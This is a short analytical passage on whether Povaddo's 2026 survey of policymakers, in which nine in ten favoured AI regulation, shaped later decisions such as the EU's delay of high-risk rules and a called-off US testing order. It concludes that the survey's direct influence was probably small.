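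No lawmaker is known to have used Povaddo's 2026 survey to justify a vote or a bill. The main decisions that followed its announcement had other visible causes. The European Commission had proposed the delay to the high-risk rules months earlier, and Trump cited the American lead over China when he called off the signing of his testing order. If policymakers had been acting on the survey, in which nine in ten of their colleagues favoured regulation, they would more likely have kept the high-risk rules on schedule and signed the order.

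The survey could still have had an influence that left no trace. A congressional aide might remember the headline when advising a senator, or a company that bought the full report might decide to stop fighting a bill. The effect was probably small, because Povaddo had already reported 82% support for more regulation in 2024 and lawmakers had little to learn from another large majority. The respondents are more likely to influence AI law through their jobs than through the survey, since some of them draft bills and others are paid to stop them.
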